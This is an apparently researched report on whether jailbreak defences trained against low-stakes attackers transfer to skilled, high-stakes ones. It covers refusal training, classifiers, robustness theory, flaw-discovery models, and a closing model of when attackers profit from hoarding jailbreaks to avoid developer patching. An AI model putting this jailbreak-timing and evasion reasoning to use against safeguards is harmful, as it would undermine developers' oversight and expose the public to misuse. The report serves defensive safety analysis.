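# Does hardening AI models against low-stakes attackers today protect against high-stakes threats later?

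## The case for early deployment and the assumption it rests on

Large language models are AI systems that produce text and code in response to written requests. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build them and sell access to the public. Some users want help with things the companies forbid, from spam and fraud to malicious software and biological weapons. The companies therefore add safeguards, and some users try to get around them.

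OpenAI has long argued for *iterative deployment*, in which a company releases steadily more capable models and uses the lessons of each to make the next one safer. Some of those lessons come from hobbyists and petty criminals who misuse a new model. The company works out how they did it and repairs the weakness. If the repairs last, years of fairly harmless attacks will have tested the company's defences before its first really dangerous attacker arrives.

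Whether they do last depends on *transfer*, the degree to which hardening against some attackers also protects against others, or hardening one model also protects other models. *Hardening* means changing a model, or the system around it, so that known attacks stop working. A *low-stakes adversary* is an attacker with little skill, money or time, or one whose success would do little harm. A *high-stakes threat* is an attack, often by a skilled and well-funded attacker, that could do severe or irreversible harm. A *threat model* is a defender's written statement of what they assume an attacker knows, wants and can do.

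### Jailbreaks and the defences against them

A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The user might disguise the request, set it inside a story, or split it into parts that look innocent one at a time. Most jailbreaks work on some requests and fail on others. Developers worry more about a *universal jailbreak*, which works across a whole class of harmful requests, because a serious project such as making a weapon takes many questions. Researchers score attacks by *attack success rate*, the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, on which the attack works. The rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. If attempts are independent, an attack that works 1% of the time has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and a more than 99% chance in 500.

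Refusal training is the oldest of the common defences. A model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, including much about chemistry and computer security. The developer then trains it further on examples of declining harmful requests. This changes how the model tends to behave but leaves most of its knowledge in place, so a jailbreak only needs a wording that doesn't trigger a refusal. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, lists removing the dangerous knowledge itself, by filtering the training data or by "unlearning", as a separate measure.

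A *safety classifier* is a separate, smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it judges harmful. Developers train it on examples labelled harmful or harmless. They can retrain it without changing the main model, so it is a convenient place to fix weaknesses. With a classifier in place, an attacker must both get a useful answer from the model and get the exchange past the classifier. A stricter classifier stops more attacks but also turns away more honest users, such as biology students.

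In *adversarial training*, developers teach a model to resist attacks. They collect attacks, pair each with the response they want, train the model on the pairs, and then attack the new version to gather material for another round. Some of the attacks come from real users and others from *red-teaming*, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The method plainly helps against the attacks in the training set, but it is much less certain how well it works against attacks unlike them. Engineers use the term *distribution shift* for any change between the inputs a system was trained on and the inputs it receives later. Attackers cause this shift deliberately when they build an *adaptive attack*, which is designed with knowledge of the defence.

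Safeguards differ in how much they depend on examples of past attacks. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from August 2026, sorts current practice into five kinds: filtering of training data, further training of the finished model, monitoring, control over who gets access, and evaluation before release. A developer can filter data or check customers' identities without having seen any jailbreaks. Refusal training, classifiers and adversarial training depend much more on examples, and early release is one way to get them.

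### The argument in four premises

Set out in steps, the case for letting low-stakes adversaries at a model early runs as follows.

1. The people who attack a newly released model are mostly weak: they have little skill, money or time.
2. While models are only moderately capable, a successful attack does little harm.
3. The developer finds each success and fixes the weakness behind it.
4. The fixes still protect later, when attackers are stronger, models more capable and requests more dangerous.

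It follows that a developer who releases early will be better defended against high-stakes threats than one who holds back. Anyone can check the first three premises, at least roughly, by looking at who misuses current models and what happens next. The fourth, which is the subject of this report, is a prediction.

Premise 3 also has a gap, because a developer can fix only what it finds, and an attacker who saves a working jailbreak for later gives it nothing to find. A weaker version of premise 4 may be true. Even if individual fixes go stale, the company may get better at fixing as its monitoring improves and its staff gain experience, so that each new jailbreak survives for a shorter time. OpenAI counts this as evidence of safety, and its Preparedness Framework includes "time to patching a new known jailbreak" as a measure.

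Fast repair is very useful against spam but much less useful against the harms that the framework exists to prevent, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. One of the framework's five criteria for tracking a capability is that the harm be "instantaneous or irremediable". If the first successful attack is a catastrophe, a patch comes too late. The defence has to stop an attack that nobody has reported the first time someone tries it, so the weaker version cannot replace premise 4.

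Other reasons for early release, such as the benefits to users and the time society gains to adjust, would still hold if premise 4 were false.

### How OpenAI has made the case

In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) traces the practice to GPT-2, its 2019 language model. The company released GPT-2 in stages so that people could study each version before the next appeared, and published the full model after seeing no significant misuse. In 2020, it kept GPT-3 on its own servers and sold developers access through an API, partly so that it could respond to misuse and adjust access after release.

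The best early evidence for premise 3 is in OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), a review of roughly the first two years of that arrangement. OpenAI had detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3. It had prepared mainly for political disinformation and, with its programming model Codex, for malware, but the misuse it encountered included spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. It had also capped the length of generated texts to hinder long propaganda, but a pilot study showed that such limits had little effect on violations of its rules.

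So real use corrected the company's guesses, which laboratory work alone probably would not have done. But the corrections concerned spam and offensive fiction, which are low-stakes, so they are little evidence of how a defence would fare against a weapons programme. The count of hundreds also comes without a total to compare it with. OpenAI asks in the review what kinds of incident it might still be failing to detect.

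Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the argument plainly a year later. In Good Morning America's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI will reshape society, acknowledges risks* (2023), he spoke of the need to "find the edges while the stakes are relatively low". His example of the alternative was building a "GPT-7" in secret and releasing it to the world all at once. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), published that December, credited iterative deployment with improvements to the company's safety infrastructure.

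OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement of principles from early 2025, gives a theory to support the practice. It contrasts two views of progress towards artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work. In a "discontinuous" world, AGI arrives as a jump, and experience with weaker systems teaches little about it. In a "continuous" world, AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. OpenAI says that it used to hold the discontinuous view and now holds the continuous one. Continuity would make premise 4 true, because if each model resembles the last, fixes developed for one should mostly work on the next.

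In the same document, OpenAI cautions that insights from earlier models or other training methods are "useful but not definitive for future systems and training paradigms". It goes further in a footnote to the Preparedness Framework, where it acknowledges that past deployments are an important source of information about existing risks but writes that new risks of severe harm may call for significant safeguards against "harms that have never been realized". OpenAI therefore gives premise 4 less than full weight, but it does not specify in these documents how much less.

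### Objections from Brundage, Trager and METR

Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI and first-listed author of the 2022 review, does not oppose iterative deployment. He objected to the history in the 2025 principles, where OpenAI attributes its caution over GPT-2 to the discontinuous view. He replied that the GPT-2 release was incremental, that OpenAI shared lessons at each step, and that none of it assumed a sudden jump (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). OpenAI's own 2024 comment describes the episode in much the same way.

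The history of the 2019 release matters because, if slow and restricted release was part of the method from the beginning, early deployment never meant wide deployment by default. Brundage feared that the revised history would shift the burden of proof, so that anyone urging caution would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger and the company would "otherwise, just keep shipping". The same worry applies to premise 4, because a long run of harmless attacks can be cited as a good track record when someone proposes to wait, even though it is weak evidence about harmful attacks.

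Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases very often and changes little each time. Trager added that some of OpenAI's systems could differ significantly from earlier ones. Premise 4 is most plausible when successive models are nearly the same, because attacks on the older model are then a fair sample of attacks on the newer one. The sample becomes less representative as the models differ more. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it was releasing better models more often than ever, which fits the first half of Trager's condition but doesn't show whether the changes were small.

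In any case, capabilities have advanced a long way. In the same document, OpenAI judged that even its most advanced models, with no safeguards at all, could not yet pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. Less than seventeen months later, in *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026), OpenAI rated a model "Critical" for cybersecurity for the first time. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Premise 2 was reasonable for GPT-3 but does not describe a model like Astra, and most of the low-stakes practice available in cybersecurity has already happened.

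METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, raises a different difficulty in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025). The paper lists three dangers that exist as soon as a company has a powerful model: outsiders may steal it, employees may misuse it, and it may pursue aims that nobody intended. Attacks by the public on a released product test few of the defences against these dangers. OpenAI's more recent practice, described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), covers containment during research and close monitoring during internal use as well as protection against misuse after release.

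### Three questions about transfer

Premise 4 bundles together three changes that need not go the same way.

A defence that stops today's attackers may not stop attackers with more skill, money or computing power, even if the model and the forbidden request stay the same. Making every attack harder might stop an amateur but only delay a professional. A defence trained to recognise known attacks might not even delay someone who invents new ones.

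Developers can reuse training examples and classifiers for more capable models, and OpenAI expects in its Preparedness Framework that most releases will need few additional safeguards. A more capable model may also be better at recognizing disguised harmful requests. But new abilities create new vulnerabilities. For example, a model that accepts images can be attacked through them, and experience with text would not have exposed those attacks.

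Early misusers of GPT-3 wanted to generate spam, and the lessons from their misuse may only partly carry over to more harmful requests. What developers learn about how people disguise requests might apply whatever the subject, but training a classifier to spot fraudulent advertising doesn't teach it to tell dangerous work with pathogens from ordinary microbiology. Developers also have few real examples of the most harmful requests to learn from.

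A real high-stakes threat is likely to involve all three changes at once. Experiments usually vary only one, so success in them leaves the combination untested.

### A scale for attackers

One measure of an attacker's strength is the scale of five "operational capacity" levels, OC1 to OC5, that the American research organisation RAND (2024) drew up for a study of how attackers might steal *model weights*, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same levels. The figures are upper bounds for a single operation.

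| Level | People | Time | Budget | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted attacks by better ones |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; low-priority work by capable groups |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies; also insiders, who have fewer resources but more access |
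| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The attacker's budget grows a millionfold from the top of the table to the bottom. Each level includes the capacities of those above it, so a defence that stops OC4 should also stop a hobbyist. The case for early deployment assumes that defences against weaker attackers also give some protection against stronger ones, and RAND's findings on theft cast doubt on this. Of 38 types of attack, eight were likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A company could fight off the first three levels for years without encountering any of those eight. RAND also concluded that strong security against one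 category of attack does not protect an organisation from the others.

RAND drew these judgements largely from interviews with 32 experts. They concern theft more than conversations with a model, and RAND explicitly excluded misuse through a model's ordinary interface. The measures of time and money apply fairly well to jailbreaking, but the measure of skill applies less well, because a group may include an excellent virologist and nobody who is good at jailbreaks. The levels measure effort, and RAND's feasibility scores do not predict how often jailbreaks succeed.

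### Whom the safeguards are supposed to stop

Companies' published policies show how far up this scale their safeguards are meant to reach. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July 8, 2026, ties safeguards to capability thresholds. One threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic promises to guard against such misuse with its "ASL-3" protections, which include safety classifiers, access controls, red-teaming and rewards for outsiders who report jailbreaks. It expects these protections to meet its standard but says it cannot make guarantees given "continually adaptive attackers".

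A further threshold concerns novel weapons, where the attacker is a much stronger team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top international programmes. The team's budget falls between OC3 and OC4. Anthropic plans to respond by applying protections "at least as strong as" ASL-3 to a wider range of uses. It recommends a stricter standard for the industry as a whole, that even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak models reliably, but says it cannot commit to such recommendations unilaterally. The minimum it promises against the expert team is therefore the standard it set for the undergraduate. Anthropic may well do better in practice, but its written minimum assumes that protections designed for the weaker attacker will also work against the stronger one.

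State-backed users are covered at an even higher threshold, for models that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. The standard that users backed by "top-tier states" should get no significant help towards catastrophe is also a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic's own plan at that threshold includes research into security against the world's best-resourced attackers, and red-teaming that finds jailbreaks better than all the participants in its reward schemes combined.

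OpenAI's Preparedness Framework starts from a similar position. Its "High" threshold for biology concerns help to "novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the associated danger is terrorism by non-state groups using known agents. The "Critical" threshold concerns experts who create novel threats. The 2025 text lists no safeguards for that level, but commits the company to halting development until it has specified them. When discussing malicious users in general, the framework mentions professional hackers and terrorists. It includes the frequency of jailbreaks in earlier deployments among the evidence that could show a safeguard to be good enough, so OpenAI's decision procedure relies on premise 4. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was revising the framework in August 2026 as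 Astra neared the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, and that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead.

Most of these commitments, then, concern attackers up to about OC3, but states already use the public products. OpenAI's 2024 comment describes working with Microsoft to disrupt several state-linked hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 in their operations. This does not contradict premise 1 or show that the safeguards can cope with states, because RAND's levels describe operations, not organisations. An intelligence agency whose staff use a commercial chatbot for routine work may be putting no more effort into getting past its safeguards than a hobbyist would. Catching those accounts shows that monitoring is useful, but not what would happen if the same agency had a hundred people work for a year on breaking the model.

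## What theory says about attacks not yet seen

Protection transfers completely when a new attacker can use only attacks the developer has already dealt with. The new attacker can then do no better than the old ones. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, worked this out for image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories and that attackers fool by altering the pictures slightly. They call the set of alterations the defender trains against the *source* threat model, S, and the set the real attacker can use the *target* threat model, T. A classifier's *loss* is a number that rises as its answers get worse. Its loss under a threat model is an average over many pictures, taking the most damaging alteration in the set for each one. If T lies inside S, the loss under T can't exceed the loss under S, because taking options away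 from attackers never improves their best option.

In early deployment, the two sets are the other way round. Hobbyists supply S, and a strong attacker can do whatever they can and more, so S lies inside T. This implies only that the loss under T is at least as high as the loss under S, and it could be as high as total failure. For example, a developer might test two filters on a thousand known wordings of a forbidden request. One filter stores those wordings and blocks only them, while the other recognises the request in any wording. Both get perfect scores on the test, but the first fails on any new wording.

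Dai and colleagues split the developer's uncertainty into two parts. The first is sampling error, the gap between the loss measured on a small sample of attacks from S and the true loss under S. The second is the difference between the loss under S and the loss under T. Collecting a million more attacks from the same hobbyists would almost eliminate the sampling error, but the developer would know no more about the size of the second part.

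Sampling error is the easier part to handle, even for very rare failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely Anthropic's Claude models were to answer each of many automatically written requests about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. Even a request that a model almost always refuses has a small chance of getting an answer. The researchers converted each probability p to −log(−log p), a scale on which the highest values in a sample grow roughly linearly with the logarithm of the sample size. They fitted a line to the ten highest values in a small test and extended it. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a similar success with 7,725 queries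 (309 questions in 25 paraphrases each), where estimates from 30% of the queries reliably predicted the worst risks among the rest.

Both methods assume that later requests come from the same source as earlier ones, and Jones and colleagues considered only attackers who don't adapt. A developer could use such methods to predict what the next hundred thousand hobbyists will achieve, but premise 4 depends on a forecast about different attackers.

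### An upper limit on the gap

For the gap between S and T, Dai and colleagues proved an upper limit:

loss under T − loss under S ≤ ρ × σ × V(h, T)

The classifier has two stages. The first, h, turns a picture into a list of numbers called *features*, and the second turns the features into a decision. The constant σ is the most that the second stage's output can change per unit change in the features, and ρ is the most that the loss can change per unit change in that output. The *variation*, V(h, T), is the largest distance between the features of any two altered versions of the same picture within T, averaged over all pictures.

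The proof compares any attack in T with any attack in S. Their losses differ by at most ρ times the difference in their outputs, and so by at most ρ × σ times the difference in their features. Since S lies inside T, both attacks belong to T, so the variation limits how far apart their features can be.

An attack has to move the features to change the decision, so if nothing in T can move them far, it hardly matters that the defender never saw most of T. The same idea applies by analogy to language models, though they are more complicated than classifiers. If a model represents a forbidden request in nearly the same way whether it arrives in English, in a rare language or inside a story, training on the English version should help with the other two. This reason to expect help disappears if the model represents the three quite differently.

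The formula uses the variation across T, which contains attacks the defender doesn't know about. The defender can measure only the variation across S. To connect the two, Dai and colleagues need an *expansion function*, a rule that converts the variation across S into an upper limit on the variation across T for every model of the kind in use. No such rule exists if S contains only unaltered pictures, because the variation across S is then zero for every model, while the variation across T can be any size. The researchers proved that a rule exists, under a mild condition, for models whose features are simple weighted sums of the input and for attacks that differ only in how the size of an alteration is measured and limited. They also found signs of such a rule across 315 saved versions of a small neural network, but say it is unclear whether neural networks have one in general.

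The limit can also be very loose. In one test, a network trained against small alterations had a limit of 12.85 on its loss under alterations twice as large, but the measured loss was 2.44. For a network also trained to keep its variation low, the limit was 3.64 and the measured loss was 1.76. A high limit therefore doesn't show that protection will fail to transfer, although a low one is evidence that it will transfer. Networks trained for low variation were more accurate against unseen image attacks, but they usually lost some accuracy on ordinary pictures.

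A tighter version in the same paper replaces the variation with a distance between the two sets. This is the largest distance, measured in the model's features, from any attack in T to the nearest attack in S. It is zero when S and T are the same. On this account, a new attack is harmless if its features are close to those of an old one, however new it looks to a person. But a change that looks trivial to a person may still move an attack's features far from anything in the training set.

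The assumption that T contains all of S doesn't always hold for real attackers, since experts in weapons may be poor at jailbreaks. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. It shows that the difference in loss between any two attacks is limited by the sum of the distances each attack moves the model's outputs from their values on the unaltered input, plus a term for sampling error. The defender still has the same difficulty as before, because one of the two attacks may be unknown.

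### More of the same attack

Theory is more encouraging about an attacker who has more resources but uses a familiar method. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, studied jailbreaks in which a computer search finds a string of text to add to the end of a forbidden request. Longer strings work better but take more computation to find. For a much simplified language model, the researchers proved an upper limit on error under attack that depends on √(M_test) / M_train, where M_test is the length of the attacker's string and M_train is the length used in adversarial training. If the attacker's string becomes 100 times longer, the defender can keep this ratio constant by training on strings only ten times longer.

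The simplified model is very different from a chatbot. It has a single layer and predicts a number from examples in its input, while the attacker corrupts the last few examples by a limited amount. Even so, experiments on five openly available language models followed the predicted pattern. Training against attack strings of 20 tokens (the word fragments that such models read) cut the success rate of strings up to 120 tokens long by at least 30% in every experiment. Protection therefore transferred to longer attacks than the defender trained on, but these came from the same family, and the theorem doesn't cover an attacker who switches to a different one.

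### A model of finding and fixing flaws

These results apply to a defended model that no longer changes. In early deployment, however, the developer keeps fixing the model, and a simple calculation shows how much those fixes help against different attackers.

Suppose that a system has a number of separate flaws. For each hour that weak attackers spend trying, they find flaw i at an average rate of a_i. A strong attacker finds it at a rate of b_i. The developer fixes every flaw as soon as a weak attacker finds it. After T hours of weak attacks, counted over all the attackers together, flaw i is still open with probability exp(−a_i·T). The strong attacker's expected rate of success is then

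the sum, over all flaws, of b_i · exp(−a_i·T)

and the weak attackers' rate is the same sum with a_i in place of b_i at the front. Dividing one by either rate gives a rough mean time to success.

Suppose class A has 100 flaws, and weak attackers find each one at a rate of 1 per 1,000 hours. Class B has 10 flaws, and weak attackers find each one at a rate of 1 per 1,000,000 hours. A strong attacker finds each flaw in either class at a rate of 1 per 100 hours.

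| Attacks and repairs so far | Weak attackers' mean time to success | Strong attacker's mean time to success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 hours | 0.9 hours |
| 10,000 hours by weak attackers | 69,000 hours | 10 hours |
| 100,000 hours by weak attackers | 111,000 hours | 11 hours |
| 1,000 hours by strong testers | 220,000 hours | 20,000 hours |

The first 10,000 hours of testing would look very successful to the developer, because successful attacks become almost 7,000 times rarer. The strong attacker also takes 11 times as long to succeed, because most of the flaws they used to exploit were in class A, and testing has removed nearly all of those. This is real transfer, but the strong attacker still needs only ten hours on average. Ten times as much weak testing would add about one more hour, since it would remove only about one of the ten class B flaws. Even if there were only one class B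 flaw, the strong attacker would need only about 100 hours on average after the first 10,000 hours of testing.

The last row assumes the developer can hire people as good as the strong attacker. If they started with the unrepaired system, they would do far more in 1,000 hours than the public does in 100,000, because they look where the strong attacker looks.

Early release could remove even the flaws that weak attackers find slowly, because it could supply far more than 10,000 hours of attacks. A thousand people spending ten hours each would reach 10,000, and a popular product could attract many more people. Ten million hours of weak attacks would remove the flaws in class B as thoroughly as 10,000 hours removed those in class A. But no number of hours removes flaws for which a_i is zero. Weak attackers can't find these at all, perhaps because an attack needs specialist knowledge of viruses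 or a large amount of computing power.

### Anderson on open and closed systems

In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, applied a similar model to the dispute over open-source software. Supporters argued that publishing a program's code lets many people find and fix its weaknesses, while opponents argued that it helps attackers. Anderson showed that under ideal conditions the two effects cancel.

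Anderson started from the theory of *reliability growth*, which describes how software improves as testers find bugs and programmers remove them. In a large system, some bugs turn up within minutes and others take years. After t hours of testing, the bugs that take much less than t hours to find are mostly gone, and those that take much longer rarely cause failures, so most of the remaining failures come from bugs that take about t hours to find. He derived a failure rate of about K/t, where K depends on the initial quality of the code, so doubling the testing time halves the failure rate. This fits an old rule among safety engineers that a large system needs at least 100,000 hours of testing before it will run for 100,000 hours between failures.

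Now suppose hiding the code makes every bug λ times harder to find. Attackers and testers both slow down by a factor of λ, so t hours of testing remove only as many bugs as t/λ hours would have removed before. The failure rate per hour of attack is K divided by λ × (t/λ), which is K/t again.

The cancellation depends on λ being the same for every bug. If the same condition holds in early deployment, so that a strong attacker finds each flaw λ times faster than a weak one, the strong attacker's success rate is λK/t, which falls in proportion to the weak attackers' rate. The developer can then make up for an attacker who is ten times faster by collecting ten times as many hours of weak attacks, which supports premise 4.

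The opposite extreme is an attacker who finds all flaws equally fast, including those obscure to everyone else, so only the number of remaining flaws matters. Under Anderson's equations, each tenfold increase in testing removes the same number of flaws, about 2.3K. It also cuts the weak attackers' success rate to a tenth, while the strong attacker's falls by a fixed amount. The invented example mixes the two extremes, because the strong attacker is 10 times faster than the weak ones on class A but 10,000 times faster on class B.

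Attackers can have the advantage even without superior skill. Anderson imagined a system with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours to find. An attacker needs only one bug and will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours will find about 1,000 bugs, or 0.1% of them, and will almost certainly have missed the one the attacker uses. Jailbreaking could well be like this, since people can phrase a request in an enormous number of ways, but nobody can count the flaws in a language model directly.

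### When testing and use differ

*Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) gives a way to handle the many possibilities between a constant λ and no relation at all. Bishop wanted to know how reliable software would be when people used it differently from its testers. He first showed that after T tests, a single fault causes failures at a rate below 1/(eT), where e is about 2.72. This holds whether the fault is common or rare, since testers will probably have removed a common one and a rare one seldom matters. He then assumed that a fault causes failures in proportion to how often the program runs the code that contains it. If the new users run that code 50 times as often as the testers did, the limit for the fault becomes 50 times higher.

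In the flaw-discovery model, the matching ratio is b_i/a_i. After weak attackers have put in T hours, the strong attacker's rate of success through flaw i is at most b_i/a_i divided by eT. For class B the ratio is 10,000, and this limit stays above the strong attacker's original rate for that class until weak attackers have put in about 370,000 hours. Until then, the limit guarantees no reduction in that rate.

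An example from Bishop shows why the mix of tests matters as well as the number. A program has an opening section followed by two branches of equal length. If testers send 99% of runs down one branch and users later split their runs evenly, the limit on the failure rate rises about 17-fold, but it doesn't rise at all if testers split their runs evenly and users favour one branch. Extra tests also lower the limit most where earlier testing was thinnest. If a company has already watched many thousands of people try to get spam or rude stories out of a model, an hour of expert testing in an area the public ignores is therefore likely to be more useful than another hour of public attack.

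Engineers normally try to match the mix of tests to the mix of real demands, but the two may differ, as Bishop and Povyakalo point out in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*. Strong attackers create part of this mismatch deliberately. Anderson compared them to bandits in the Wild West, who can gather to rob any bank while the sheriff's men must guard every bank. He doubted that volunteers, who mostly fix what annoys them, would ever give an obscure component as much attention as an enemy government might.

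Public release does bring a variety of testers. A second tester often quickly finds several bugs in software that had come to seem very reliable to the first, and Anderson took this as an argument for large public trials. Hobbyists working in dozens of languages will probably find flaws that a small professional team would miss.

### Where the assumptions fail

In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, a later version of the argument, Anderson listed the assumptions behind his result: there are enough bugs for statistics to work, the bugs are independent, testers find them at random, and programmers fix them immediately. He expected real systems to violate these assumptions, and jailbreaks violate several of them.

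A developer may block one wording of a jailbreak but leave the model vulnerable to the same trick in other wordings. If only one repair in ten closed the underlying flaw, more than a third of class A would still be open after 10,000 hours of weak attacks in the invented example. The weak attackers' mean time to success would be 27 hours instead of 69,000, and the strong attacker's would be about two hours. Delayed repairs have a similar effect. Anderson cites a finding that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them.

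A repair can also close related flaws, which the model doesn't account for. Many of the security holes in the software of Anderson's day were *stack overflows*, in which a program writes more data into a region of memory than the region can hold. Because the holes were related, researchers could develop tools against the whole family, including holes that nobody had found yet. In the invented example, suppose that each of the 100 class A repairs has an independent 1% chance of also closing any given class B flaw. The strong attacker's mean time after 10,000 hours then rises from 10 hours to about 28. With a 5% chance, it rises to about 1,600 hours. The case for early deployment therefore needs only a modest overlap between the flaws weak attackers find and those stronger attackers would use, provided that the developer makes many repairs that each have their own chance of closing the rarer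 flaws, rather than training on a hundred variations of one trick.

Related flaws can also help the attacker. The processors that banks use to protect cash-machine PINs were about 20 years old when Anderson wrote. No attacks on them were known for two decades, mainly because few people outside the payment industry had paid them any attention. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000. Many more soon followed, and the technology became largely ineffective.

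Attackers' motivation can change just as suddenly. In the early 1990s the broadcaster Sky encrypted the channel that carried *Star Trek*. Students in Germany then had no legal way to watch it, so they put considerable effort into breaking the encryption. The flaw-discovery model treats a_i and b_i as constants, but they actually depend on how motivated attackers are.

Some fixes create new weaknesses or bring back old ones. In one experiment by Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, a classifier hardened against one kind of image alteration correctly classified 69.7% of images altered that way. After further training on only a second kind, its accuracy on the first kind fell to 45.45%. Including the earlier attacks in the later training reduced this loss, as did penalizing changes in the model's outputs, but neither prevented it entirely. Developers who retrain a model against new jailbreaks therefore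 need to test it again on older ones.

Finally, developers keep replacing the system. Anderson expected new code to cause most of the failures in mature software, and thought it might cancel out the gains from fixing old code. Even without new code, it is uncertain whether real software ever runs out of flaws. Suppose that in the invented example, new models inherit the old flaws and repairs, and add on average one flaw of each class for every 10,000 hours of weak attacks. Flaws build up until the attackers find them as fast as they arrive. Class A settles at an average of a tenth of a flaw, while Class B grows from 10 flaws towards 100 over some millions of hours. By then the weak attackers succeed only once in 5,000 hours, but the strong attacker needs about an hour, roughly the same as before the first repair.

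## Attackers who wait and attackers who learn

In the flaw-discovery model, attackers use a flaw as soon as they find it. But a skilled attacker may have good reason to wait, because using a jailbreak gives the developer a chance to notice and block it, and next year's model will probably be more useful to a criminal or a spy than this year's. If the best attackers are saving their jailbreaks, the jailbreaks a developer sees are a biased sample of those that exist.

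### When it pays to save a jailbreak

*Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a blog post from 2026, turns this worry into a small model. An attacker has a working jailbreak and must choose how many months, Δ, to wait before using it. The chance that it still works halves every h months, because the developer may improve its classifiers, someone else may find and report the same trick, or the next model may not fall for it. Meanwhile the value of a successful attack grows by one unit every τ months. If a jailbreak would earn $100 today, it would earn $200 after one such interval and $300 after two. The expected value of waiting is the chance of success times the value of success:

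U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

The best delay is easiest to find from the logarithm of U, whose slope is

1/(τ + Δ) − (ln 2)/h

The first term is the percentage rate at which a successful attack gains value, which falls over time because each new unit is a smaller share of the total. The second is the rate at which the jailbreak is dying, which stays constant. Waiting pays as long as the first is larger. They are equal when τ + Δ = h/ln 2, so the best delay is

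Δ* = max(0, h/ln 2 − τ)

The post sets τ to 4.3 months, METR's estimate of the doubling time for the length of tasks that AI models can complete. With a half-life of 12 months, the best delay is 17.3 − 4.3, or about 13 months.

| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best delay | Chance it still works by then | Expected value, if immediate use is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | None | 100% | 1.0 |
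| 6 months | 4 months | 60% | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 |
| 24 months | 30 months | 42% | 3.4 |
| 60 months | 82 months | 39% | 7.8 |

The attacker attacks immediately if the half-life is below τ × ln 2, which is about three months. METR's newer estimate of the doubling time, from November 2026, is 3.6 months, which lowers the threshold to 2.5 months and lengthens the 13-month delay by less than a month. The half-life matters more, since each extra month of half-life adds 1.44 months of waiting. Nobody has published a good estimate of the half-life for privately held jailbreaks. The 60-month row matches the median survival time that the post cites for software flaws unknown to the vendor.

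Different flaws will have different half-lives. If weak attackers put 10,000 hours a month into the invented system from the previous section, the half-life is about two days for a class A flaw and almost six years for a class B flaw. A strong attacker who knew one of each would use the class A flaw immediately and save the class B flaw for about eight years. The flaws most worth saving are the ones weak attackers seldom find, so hoarding hides the flaws that early release was already least likely to expose.

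### Linear value, a known half-life and a patient attacker

According to the post, value could grow faster or slower than the linear rate it assumes. If the value doubled every 4.3 months instead of growing by one unit, any jailbreak with a half-life above 4.3 months would be worth saving for as long as the growth continued. If the value stopped growing at two units, the attacker whose jailbreak has a 12-month half-life would wait only 4.3 months.

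The assumption that today's model is worth one unit matters more. If it is worth v units, the best delay becomes h/ln 2 − vτ. For an attacker who can do nothing useful with today's model, v is zero, so that attacker always waits, however short the half-life. The post suggests that many competent groups are in roughly this position, with the skills to build strong jailbreaks but no reason to do so while models are too weak for their purposes. They may have no stockpile. Patching faster won't make them attack sooner, and a developer will first encounter them when a model becomes good enough to attract them.

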